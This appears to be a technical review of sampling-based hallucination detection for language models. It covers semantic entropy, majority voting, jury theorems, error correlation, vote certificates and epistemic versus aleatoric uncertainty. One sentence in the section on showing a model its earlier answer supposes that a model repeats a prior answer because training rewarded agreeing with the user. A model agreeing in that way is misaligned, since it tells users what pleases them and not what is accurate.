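Sampling appeals to users largely because it has few requirements. A trained detector needs labelled examples of errors, and Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier got worse when the new questions differed from its training questions. Fact-checking against documents requires documents that cover the subject. Methods that read token probabilities or internal states don't work with a service that returns only text. SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy need only the text of the replies, although both usually use a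 second model to compare them.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work because it requires no retraining and can be used with different models. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also list among the strengths of such methods that they need no labelled data or outside evidence. They add that uncertainty-based detectors often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

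In practice, semantic entropy still needs some labeled data. It can rank answers from least to most suspect without labels, but flagging likely errors requires a threshold, and choosing one that catches, say, 80% of errors takes a set of questions with known answers.

### Recent results and cheaper versions

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports some of the best recent results, using ten extra samples per question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 54% of the time. The average probability that its samples entailed its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, and semantic entropy reached 0.83. The model's token probabilities reached only 0.54, barely better than guessing. On programming tasks, the share of samples that behaved the same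 as the original program had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 across four models.

Semantic entropy's advantage over token probabilities doesn't hold for every model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA, one measure based on the token probabilities of a single reply scored 0.84, the same as semantic entropy. The difference between models may be because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. Its uncertainty may affect which line of reasoning it follows, but by the time it writes the answer, it may be nearly certain. Semantic entropy's score also depends on the type of question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was only 0.57 on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

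Chauhan and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine many such scores. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and combining scores helped with as few as 100 labelled answers. Combinations that used only the text of the replies did nearly as well as those that also used probabilities. Unlike computing a single score, training the classifier requires labelled answers, but this adds little burden for a user who already needs them to set a threshold.

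An independent comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found much lower scores. It tested 16 detectors on four open models and 17 datasets, with five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, and SelfCheckGPT with NLI had 0.63 to 0.74. A simple score based on a single reply's token probabilities did better than semantic entropy for all four models. These tests used newer models, a wider mix of questions and half as many samples as the original tests, so they don't isolate the cause of the drop. They suggest that 0.79 is a poor estimate of semantic entropy's AUROC on a new task. Comparing samples was still usually better than asking the models to state their confidence.

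A simpler comparison of the samples may sometimes be enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested a Llama model small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Word overlap among its samples had an AUROC of 0.836 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.723 for SelfCheckGPT with NLI and 0.691 for semantic entropy. But the model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

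Drawing the samples takes most of the compute. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that draws more samples for harder questions. They report matching the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples, and getting a useful estimate from a single sample.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removes the need for repeated sampling once a detector has been trained. The probes are small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states, in some cases before the model has written a word. They need access to those states, so they don't work with services that return only text. In the OpenHalDet tests on question answering, the probes roughly matched semantic entropy on one model and beat it on the other three, by as much as 0.81 to 0.63. The probes can do better than semantic entropy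 itself if five samples give only a noisy estimate of the entropy and training on many questions averages out the noise.

Estimating disagreement with less compute doesn't help if the samples hardly vary. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* warns that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly the same answer every time even when they are uncertain, and proposes further training to vary their answers more.

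## The objection that more samples only reveal the model's favourite answer

Voting and error-flagging both start from how often each answer appears among the samples. The objection is that drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the probabilities the model already assigns to its answers. With enough samples, the vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true.

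### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

The proof uses little more than the law of large numbers. For a single question, let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer, p₂ the probability of the second most probable answer, and Δ = p₁ − p₂.

1. The samples are independent once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, so each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the batch grows.
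2. Once the batch is large enough, every share lies within Δ/2 of its probability.
3. The modal answer's share is then above p₁ − Δ/2, and every other share is below p₂ + Δ/2. These two limits are the same number, so the modal answer is in the lead.
4. The vote returns the leading answer, which is the modal one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, draw the consequence for a whole benchmark. The chance of a correct vote goes to 1 on every question whose modal answer is right and to 0 on every question whose modal answer is wrong. Average accuracy therefore converges to the modal-hit rate, which doesn't depend on the number of samples. (The proof assumes that no two answers tie exactly for first place.)

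For any confidence level below 100%, there is also a number of samples after which the most probable answer stays in the lead permanently. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that an answer's share of n samples differs from its probability by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The lead becomes permanent because this bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### How many samples it takes

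After n samples, the modal answer leads the runner-up by about nΔ votes, while the random scatter in that lead grows only with the square root of n. The lead outgrows the scatter when nΔ exceeds √n, which happens at about 1/Δ² samples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, give a precise version. A vote finds the modal answer with probability at least 1 − δ if

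n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

With 1/Δ² samples or fewer, some answer distributions still make the vote fail a fixed fraction of the time. For 95% confidence, the formula requires 67 samples at a gap Δ of 0.30, 267 at 0.15 and about 2,400 at 0.05. These numbers are conservative, and a vote often needs fewer samples.

Huang and colleagues define the gap as the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and assume it is positive. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same assumption for a question with m possible answers. With n samples and a gap of Δ, the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer is then at most (m − 1)·exp(−nΔ²/2). The paper calls this result "deliberately label-aware", because nobody can check the assumption without knowing the right answer. If a wrong answer leads instead, the same calculation shows how fast the vote settles on that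 answer.

Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide to when sampling should stop, the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This number can be far below the number of samples needed. Two answers with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 give an effective number of 2, but 1/Δ² is 2,500, and by List and Goodin's figures, a majority vote over 101 samples picks the more probable answer only 58% of the time.

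### When the favourite answer is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question has probability 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.45. The remaining 0.25 is spread so thinly that no two samples ever share any of the other answers. With ties broken at random, the results are:

| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 29% | 97% |
| 20 | 22% | 99.9% |
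| 50 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 4% | over 99.9% |

The vote improves slightly at first because the rare answers lose to any answer that appears twice. After that, only the two common answers compete, and the wrong one wins more often as samples are added. Coverage is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, since it fails only when all n samples miss the right answer. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever the right answer is possible but isn't the most likely one, more samples eventually make the vote worse while coverage keeps improving.

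On a benchmark that mixes questions of different kinds, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. If a model gets half of a set of two-option questions right 80% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, a single sample is right on 62.5% of them overall. A majority vote among 11 samples reaches about 68%, because it gets nearly all of the easier half right and lowers accuracy on the harder half only modestly. With 101 samples, accuracy drops to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as more are added, so a test that stopped at 11 samples would miss the decline.

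Coverage over a benchmark never falls as samples are added. Its limit is the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly, and it often approaches that limit slowly. The earlier model, for example, errs 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. If it erred at its average rate of 50% on every question, coverage would be 99.9% after ten samples. The true figure is 83%, because about a third of the hard questions still have no correct sample. When success rates vary smoothly from question to question and some are close to zero, Bay and Yearick derive a power law, in which the share of questions still missed after n samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

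High coverage is weak evidence of knowledge, because 20 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99.7% of the time. High coverage also doesn't help someone who has to give one answer and cannot recognise the right one among the samples.

### Jurors who share the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find this puzzling. The wind might blow an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the hair might convince every juror. The theorem rules out such a failure by assuming that votes are independent given the truth. That would be reasonable if each new juror brought new, independent evidence, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence.

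In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. They make three assumptions:

- Given the evidence, the truth makes no further difference to how anyone votes.
- Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another.
- Whatever the evidence is, each juror has a better than even chance of voting as an ideal observer would. This observer doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as possible.

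As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Shared evidence therefore lowers the limit on the jury's accuracy, whereas in earlier models of dependent jurors, such as those who follow opinion leaders, moderate dependence only slowed the approach to 1.

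Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, and each juror matches the ideal observer 70% of the time. One vote for "guilty" raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 66%. Three unanimous votes raise it to 84%, and ten raise it to just under 90%. More jurors cannot raise it above 90%, because the likelihood ratio of the whole jury's verdict cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. A court that convicts only above 95% could therefore never convict on this jury's vote. If the votes had been independent given the truth, and each 70% accurate, ten unanimous votes would have had a likelihood ratio of about 4,800.

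The first two assumptions fit repeated sampling well. The truth influences the samples through the training data, the model and the prompt, and once the model and prompt are fixed, the samples are independent. Dietrich and List hold that a theorist should assume independence only conditional on the latest common cause of the votes. For samples, that cause is the trained model and its prompt.

The third assumption is doubtful, because nothing guarantees that a sample will usually match the best reading of the training data. The documents might support 1931 as the year the bridge opened while the model gives 1913 most often. The vote then converges to the model's most common answer, which can be worse than the ideal observer's. One could save the theorem by defining the modal answer as the ideal reading, but it would then only repeat the convergence proof.

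Agreement among samples may also contain information that the simplest version of the jury model leaves out. In that version, all evidence is equally easy to interpret, so in a very large jury a unanimous vote supports the verdict no more than a 70% vote does. Dietrich and List's more general version lets the difficulty vary, so a language model's samples could agree more often when it is right.

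### Counting effective votes

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, expresses the cost of shared mistakes as a number of lost votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing all of them is less informative than interviewing the same number of strangers. If each pair of answers has an error correlation of r, then n answers are worth

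effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each answer is right with probability s, the share of right answers among n independent ones has variance s(1 − s)/n. A correlation of r between each pair of answers multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number in the formula is the number of independent answers that would have the same variance as the correlated ones. At r = 0.3, eight answers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 3.3, for any number of answers.

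Nitarach chose a correlation of 0.3 as an illustration. Bay and Yearick measured the correlation, r, both within and across questions. They used a small Llama model's answers to 500 competition problems, with 256 samples per problem in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce, which put r within a question at about 0.0007. At that value, eight attempts would count as 7.96 independent ones. Across questions, r was between 0.4 and 0.6 for this model and two larger Llama models.

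Both values can be correct because one describes a whole test and the other a single question. Uneven difficulty alone gives the earlier model with error rates of 90% and 10% an r of 0.64 across the test, while its r on any one question is 0. Applying r = 0.3 to eight attempts at one problem treats shared difficulty as if it were dependence between the attempts. Bay and Yearick separate the two in a formula:

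total r = r across questions + (1 − r across questions) × r within a question

For the small Llama model this predicts 0.402, and measuring the total directly gave 0.401.

The value of r across questions matters for estimating a model's accuracy on a benchmark. At r = 0.47, even 10,000 samples of one question provide only about as much information as two independent observations, so it is better to sample new questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) show in *Realized versus Population Reliability* that, for a fixed total number of samples, taking one sample per question gives the most precise estimate of an average over questions. When the task is instead to find the model's most common answer to a single question, r is close to zero and nearly every sample counts as an independent observation.

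Nitarach also tried to measure r within questions, got a negative value in all 19 cases, and concluded that sampling at temperature 1 had already removed the correlation. But the calculation must give a negative value for any batch that contains both right and wrong answers, because it compares the pairs of right answers in the batch with the success rate of that same batch. The result is always −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts. The reported values of −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight match this formula.

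Samples for the same question can be truly dependent if they share some of their text. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe give the example of methods that sample one opening and then branch into many continuations. In the earlier example with three possible openings, separate samples favour the answer 18 by 60% to 40%, so a large vote almost always returns 18. If all the samples continue from one randomly chosen opening, then in 40% of batches every sample answers 26, however large the batches are.

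### Why correlation alone does not defeat voting

The effective number of votes describes how precisely a batch measures an average. It doesn't determine whether the majority is right. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that for two-option questions, as votes are added, the chance of a wrong majority converges to the probability that the voters' shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. These can be any circumstances the voters share, such as the difficulty of the question. The resulting probability is a floor on the error rate that adding votes cannot remove, and its formula does not include r.

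Two invented models show how much this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 60% on half the questions, 100% on the rest | 40% on a fifth of the questions, 90% on the rest |
| Accuracy of one sample | 80% | 80% |
| r across questions | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Most effective votes possible | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy of an unlimited vote | 100% | 80% |

Voting removes all of model A's errors but, in the long run, doesn't improve model B's accuracy, even though the formula for effective votes gives the same result for both. Voting can also fail when the correlation is low. A model that is right 45% of the time on every question has r = 0, but with enough samples its majority answer is almost always wrong.

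Some calculations do produce an error floor from r, but they rely on an assumption about how success rates vary. Bay and Yearick's approximation assumes a bell curve and predicts that an unlimited vote would be right 93% of the time for both models in the table. Aksu shows that any positive r creates a floor in a common simulation method based on normal distributions. That method allows every success rate between 0 and 1, so some questions always fall below one half.

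When there are more than two possible answers, the right answer can win a vote among the samples without appearing in more than half of them, as long as it is the most common. Bay and Yearick's small Llama model gave the right answer in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the competition problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. On the 25% of problems that make up the difference, the right answer won because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers.

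Results from a newer model also show how little r reveals by itself. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM8K and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. For each question they used a first batch to pick the leading answer, then measured how often later samples matched it. The correlation across questions was similar on the two sets, at 0.44 and 0.48. On average, though, the leading answer received about 98% of the later samples on GSM8K and only about 42% on AIME. (These correlations concern agreement with the leading answer, so they don't show how often that answer was right.)

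### Certificates for a vote

Some recent methods issue a statistical certificate with the vote, a guarantee with a stated error rate that holds no matter when sampling stops. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) compares the leading answer with the runner-up and with all the remaining answers combined, and stops sampling when the leader is clearly ahead in both comparisons. The chance that the returned answer is not the model's modal answer is then at most ε, a level chosen in advance.

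Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe analyse a related certificate that works like a series of bets. A first batch of samples supplies a candidate answer. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new sample, bets part of the stake, for example half, that the candidate will appear. With half bet each time, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate appears and by 0.5 if it does not. If the candidate's true probability is one half or less, these bets make no money on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 5%. A stake of 20 therefore certifies, with a 5% error rate, that the candidate's probability is above one half. Eight matching samples in a row are enough to reach it. Because the limit covers the whole series of bets, checking after every sample does not weaken it, as it did with simpler stopping rules.

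If we apply this procedure to the model that answers 1913 in 70% of its samples, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 40 samples. The certificate is valid because 1913 is the model's majority answer, even though the bridge opened in 1931.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan state explicitly that their guarantee concerns the modal answer. They justify returning it by showing that it minimises expected error, where an error is a mismatch with another random answer from the same model. The modal answer is thus the best prediction of the model's next answer. They call certification a natural measure of reliability when nobody can check the answers, which is reasonable if reliability means repeatability. They also found that the modal answer tends to have a clearer lead on easier problems. This suggests a link with accuracy, but the certificate doesn't depend on one.

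Certificates differ in how large a lead they require. When one wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the right one 0.30, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximate formula gives about 200 samples to certify the wrong answer at a 5% error rate. The method in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* requires an absolute majority, so it should certify neither answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's second comparison also fails in the earlier example, with the right answer at 0.3 and seven wrong ones at 0.1 each, because the answers behind the top two add up to 0.6. *CITE* (2026) can still certify the modal answer in such cases, provided the user names it in advance.

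A certificate for one question is also weak evidence of the model's consistency on others. On AIME, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's betting rule certified the leading answer on 24% of the questions, even though the leading answer's probability averaged less than one half. Each certificate may be correct for its own question. To test consistency across a set, they place each bet on the average result from a new question, and this version certified nothing on AIME. The same bets could test accuracy if they paid out for right answers instead of matching ones, but that would require questions with known answers.

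## The objection that one predictive distribution cannot show what a model does not know

A certificate can show that a model firmly favours one answer, but it would be more useful to learn whether the model has any grounds for that answer. A short argument shows that even a large batch of samples may not reveal this, because a model with grounds for its answer and a model that is guessing can produce the same distribution of samples.

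Take one prompt and two models, A and B. Model A is well informed about the question and model B is not, but they give the same probability p(a) to every possible answer a. Fresh samples are independent once the model and prompt are fixed, so the probability of a batch is the product of its answers' probabilities:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | A) = p(a₁) × … × p(aₙ) = P(a₁, …, aₙ | B)

Models A and B are equally likely to produce any given batch of samples, so any statistic computed from the batch, such as its agreement rate or semantic entropy, has the same distribution under both. The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore 1, however many samples are drawn.

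When a question has several right answers, two models can have the same predictive distribution even though only one of them knows the answers. Heat, fuel and oxygen make up the "fire triangle", the three things a fire needs. A model that has learned this might name each of them a third of the time when asked for one component. A model that only vaguely associates the three words with the phrase, and has no information about which of them belong, could do the same.

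Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a related result in which the model stays the same and the truth varies. They measure what a model does not know by its divergence from p\*, the true distribution of right answers:

divergence = Σ p\*(a) × ln[p\*(a) / p(a)], over all answers a

Whatever distribution a model has over K answers, its divergence from the truth could be 0 or at least ln K, depending on what the truth is. The divergence is 0 if the true distribution is the same as the model's. It is at least ln K if the model's least probable answer is the only right one, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. For a model that splits its answers evenly three ways, the divergence is 0 if all three answers are equally good and 1.10 if only one of them is right.

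The argument applies to fresh samples for one prompt. Models that have the same predictive distribution for that prompt may still differ in their internal states or in how they respond to a hint, and several methods are designed to use these differences.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the question and would remain however much the model knew. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two unfinished sentences about Vänern, a Swedish lake. A model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact. Even a perfectly informed model would be unsure how to continue "Vänern is", because many continuations are natural.

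The division is less clear for language than for dice. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that asking the user will settle what an unclear question means, even though more training won't.

Information theory offers a way to separate the two kinds. Instead of one model, imagine a range of candidate models θ, each weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. Averaging their predictions gives a single answer distribution, and its entropy splits into two terms:

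H(answer) = average over θ of H(answer | θ) + I(answer; θ)

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that remains within each candidate's prediction. The last term, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much someone would learn about the answer by finding out which candidate is right. It is zero if all the candidates make the same prediction, and equals the whole entropy if each candidate is certain but they favour different answers.

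When the only candidate is a single fixed model, the average entropy is that model's own entropy, and the mutual information is zero however little the model knows. Sampling can estimate the total entropy very precisely, but the samples contain no information about how it would divide between these two terms if there were other candidates. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the same loss occurs when a learner merges many hypotheses into one prediction, because epistemic uncertainty is then "averaged out".

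This helps explain why researchers describe the same measurement in opposite ways. Researchers who work on semantic entropy usually treat the spread of samples as a sign of missing knowledge, while *Uncovering Confident Failures* describes self-consistency as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Under the formula, all of one model's spread is aleatoric. Treating it as epistemic requires also assuming that the question has one right answer, so that an informed model would not vary its answers.

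Using several different models is one way to supply the missing distribution. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, even among the 5% of answers with the lowest single-model uncertainty, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Tomov and colleagues show that this method also fails when a question has several right answers. If three models are each certain of a different part of the fire triangle, the mutual information is at its maximum, yet the average of their predictions is an even split among three correct answers.

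Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, note that nobody has a practical way to compute the mutual information for something as large as a language model. They instead estimate a variance from one model's weights by calculating how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in those weights. On reasoning tasks with five models of up to 8 billion parameters, this epistemic measure predicted errors slightly less well than measures of ordinary spread. The method also requires access to the weights and assumes that small random changes to them fairly represent the other models that training might have produced.

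### One toss and two tosses

Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair predicts heads with probability 1/2. So does someone who has never seen the coin and considers every probability of heads, θ, from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their predictions differ only for more than one toss. The first person gives two heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while the second gives the average of θ² over all values of θ, which is 1/3. This is higher because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

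| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ten heads in a row | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Entropy of one toss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy once the bias is known | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.193 |

Suppose two language models hold these beliefs, and a user asks each to predict one toss, then asks again in a new conversation. Every reply is heads with probability 1/2, and the second reply doesn't depend on the first. Both models therefore predict two heads a quarter of the time, and the difference between 1/4 and 1/3 never appears. It would appear only if the user asked for both tosses together, or revealed the first result before asking for the second.

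*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes marginal predictions, which cover one outcome, from joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together. In its example, one agent thinks that each toss of a coin comes up tails with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Another thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the coin always lands tails and a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads. Their marginal predictions are identical, but the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark built on this distinction, found clear differences among learning methods when it scored their joint predictions of ten outcomes.

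The mutual information only partly summarises the difference. A coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads produces almost exactly the same three entropy figures as the coin of unknown bias, although the two cases represent quite different beliefs about the bias. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) criticises the standard decomposition on these grounds.

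Ordinary neural networks make joint predictions by multiplying marginal ones, which treats the outcomes like flips of a coin whose bias is known. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) gives the network an extra input that shifts its predictions, and averaging over the values of this input makes the predicted outcomes depend on one another. Ahdritz and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tried such networks on simple classification tasks, using at most 100 million parameters, and have had limited success elsewhere.

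Language models can produce joint predictions without added components, because they can write two answers in one reply or read one answer before giving another. It is hard to make the dependence between those answers reflect what the model does not know.

### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to show what it does not know. For each question they collect two answers drawn independently from the true source, for example from two randomly chosen experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. The researchers compare the second task to a student peeking at someone else's paper. Seeing the first answer can improve the model's prediction of the second only if the model doesn't already match the experts' answer distribution.

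For any answer y, two numbers are enough to measure the copying. They are p(y), the probability that the model gives y before seeing a first answer, and c(y), the probability that it gives y after seeing y as the first answer.

variance = p(y) × (c(y) − p(y))

confidence = p(y) / c(y)

For the fair coin, p and c are both 1/2, so the variance is 0 and the confidence is 1. For the coin of unknown bias, c is 2/3, so the variance is 1/12 and the confidence is 0.75. A bias spread evenly between 0 and 1 has exactly this variance.

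Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, over all the questions the model cannot tell apart. They also prove that the share of replies the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence.

In one test, more than 50 people labelled each photograph, and the networks predicted the share of people who chose each label. The best pair-trained network predicted that its squared error would be 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks predicted 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. After the researchers made the task harder, the ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148 but its prediction stayed at 0.014.

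In a language test, a model with 19 million parameters learned to make true remarks about the digits of π. It saw early digits often in training and later ones rarely. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, its confidence was 0.53 in "That's an even number" and 0.09 in a remark that spelled out "seven". These values are close to 1/2 and 1/10, the chances that such remarks are true of a random digit. But its confidence in "Sure, that's six", which also has a 1/10 chance, was 0.25. Filtering replies by confidence gave a rate of false statements similar to or lower than that of other common filters, including one that grouped sampled answers by meaning. Some confidence values were above 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model.

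The method assumes that the pair predictions are calibrated and that paired answers are available, but the text that language models learn from seldom includes paired answers. It also measures errors against the experts' answers, so a model that copies a misconception the experts share receives full confidence. The method adds nothing for questions on which the experts always give the same answer. A calibrated model would then always copy the first answer, so c(y) would be 1 and the confidence would reduce to p(y), the probability that plain sampling already estimates.

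Johnson and colleagues hope that the method will scale to large pretrained models, but their largest model had 85 million parameters.

### A larger model in place of the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues avoid the need for paired answers by using a larger model's predictions as a proxy for the truth. They collected tokens at which a small model's predictions had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to an even choice among four to eight tokens. If a much larger model put almost all its probability on one token, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was about the same as the small model's, they counted it as aleatoric. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the small model's internal states.

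With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen in training. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. So for tokens with similar entropy, the exact value was almost useless for predicting whether the larger model would be certain, while the small model's internal states were very informative. The probe, trained only on Wikipedia, also worked fairly well on code, with an AUROC of 0.82. A probe for Pythia, another family of open models, dropped from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

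These scores come from an easier version of the task, in which the researchers left out tokens where the larger model's predictions were only moderately confident. When they included such tokens, accuracy for one pair of LLaMA models fell from about 85% to about 75%.

The test assumes that the larger model is certain only when there is something to know. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model has gaps in its own knowledge, which put some tokens in the wrong class. The choice of tokens matters even more for self-consistent errors, because the test starts from tokens where the small model is unsure and so never examines the small model's confident mistakes.

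### Showing the model an earlier answer

Both methods need something beyond the model. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, try to obtain a joint prediction from an ordinary model by prompting alone. They put earlier answers into the prompt, ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. They assume that right answers to a question are independent of one another, so an earlier answer in the prompt should not affect an informed model's next answer. Any dependence between successive answers then indicates missing knowledge, and their mutual information is a lower bound on the model's divergence from the truth. For two tosses, the mutual information would be 0 for the fair coin and 0.057 for the coin of unknown bias.

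Low mutual information proves little, because it is only a lower bound on the model's ignorance. A model that answers 1913 every time, with or without its earlier answer in the prompt, has a mutual information of zero even if the bridge opened in 1931. A high value can also mislead. A model might repeat an earlier answer because its training rewarded agreement with the user, or avoid it because it treats a repeated question as a request for something new. Pair training rewards a model for copying an earlier answer exactly as much as its ignorance warrants, but ordinary training doesn't.

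Evidence from a closely related test is mixed. Ahdritz and colleagues took a prompt, added one of the model's own likely next tokens, and then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the token if it lacked a fact and to ignore it if many continuations were acceptable. A small model trained on artificial questions behaved this way. It copied the answer when a question's random answer had stayed fixed during training, but not when the answer had changed every time.

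On real text, with the 30-billion-parameter model's certainty as the reference, the test had an AUROC of 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.56 for LLaMA 7B's own entropy. On three sizes of Pythia, the test scored 0.53 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a comparison of prompt formats, removing the marker between the two copies that signals the start of a new document lowered the LLaMA score from 0.68 to 0.56. How much a model copies evidently depends on the model family and prompt layout as well as on what the model knows.

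### The reply from calibration

The best defence of plain sampling is that a model's answers normally do vary when it lacks the information to answer correctly. A calibrated model rarely assigns high probability to a wrong answer, so in these cases it usually has to divide its probability among several answers.

Tomov and colleagues make this precise for questions with exactly one right answer, where the divergence from the truth is −ln p(right answer). For every such question, a widely spread predictive distribution guarantees that the model does not know the answer. For example, if the entropy over two answers is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 0.80.

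A narrow spread carries a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.2, the leading answer has a probability of about 95% or more, but it may be the wrong answer. Let s be the share of questions with such low entropy, and let L be the average of −ln p(right answer) over all questions. Then

share of low-entropy questions with the right answer in the lead ≥ 1 − L / (3.0 × s)

where 3.0 is −ln 0.05. If s is 0.8 and L is 0.3, at least 87.5% of the leading answers are right. If L is 1.5, the formula guarantees only 37.5%, and once L reaches 2.4 it guarantees nothing. L is a measure of accuracy, and nobody can calculate it without the right answers.

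Calibration also puts a ceiling on self-consistent errors. If a calibrated model gives an answer probability p, the chance that the answer is wrong and that all n samples nevertheless give it is

(1 − p) × pⁿ

This probability is largest when p = n / (n + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten samples. A calibrated model therefore gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples on at most about 3.5% of questions, and in all twenty samples on at most about 1.8%. Less probable answers to the same question add almost nothing to these figures. If the rate is clearly higher on a large set of questions, the model is miscalibrated on that set, and the excess is a rough measure of how badly.

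This makes the reply testable, but not by sampling alone. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and every batch is unanimous. The model is calibrated on those questions if all 100 answers are right and badly miscalibrated if 40 are wrong, but the samples are the same either way. Someone has to check the answers against a key and then assume that new questions resemble the checked ones. Ahdritz and colleagues describe pretrained models as remarkably well calibrated, but this applies to token probabilities in question-answering tests, and later training can change the calibration.

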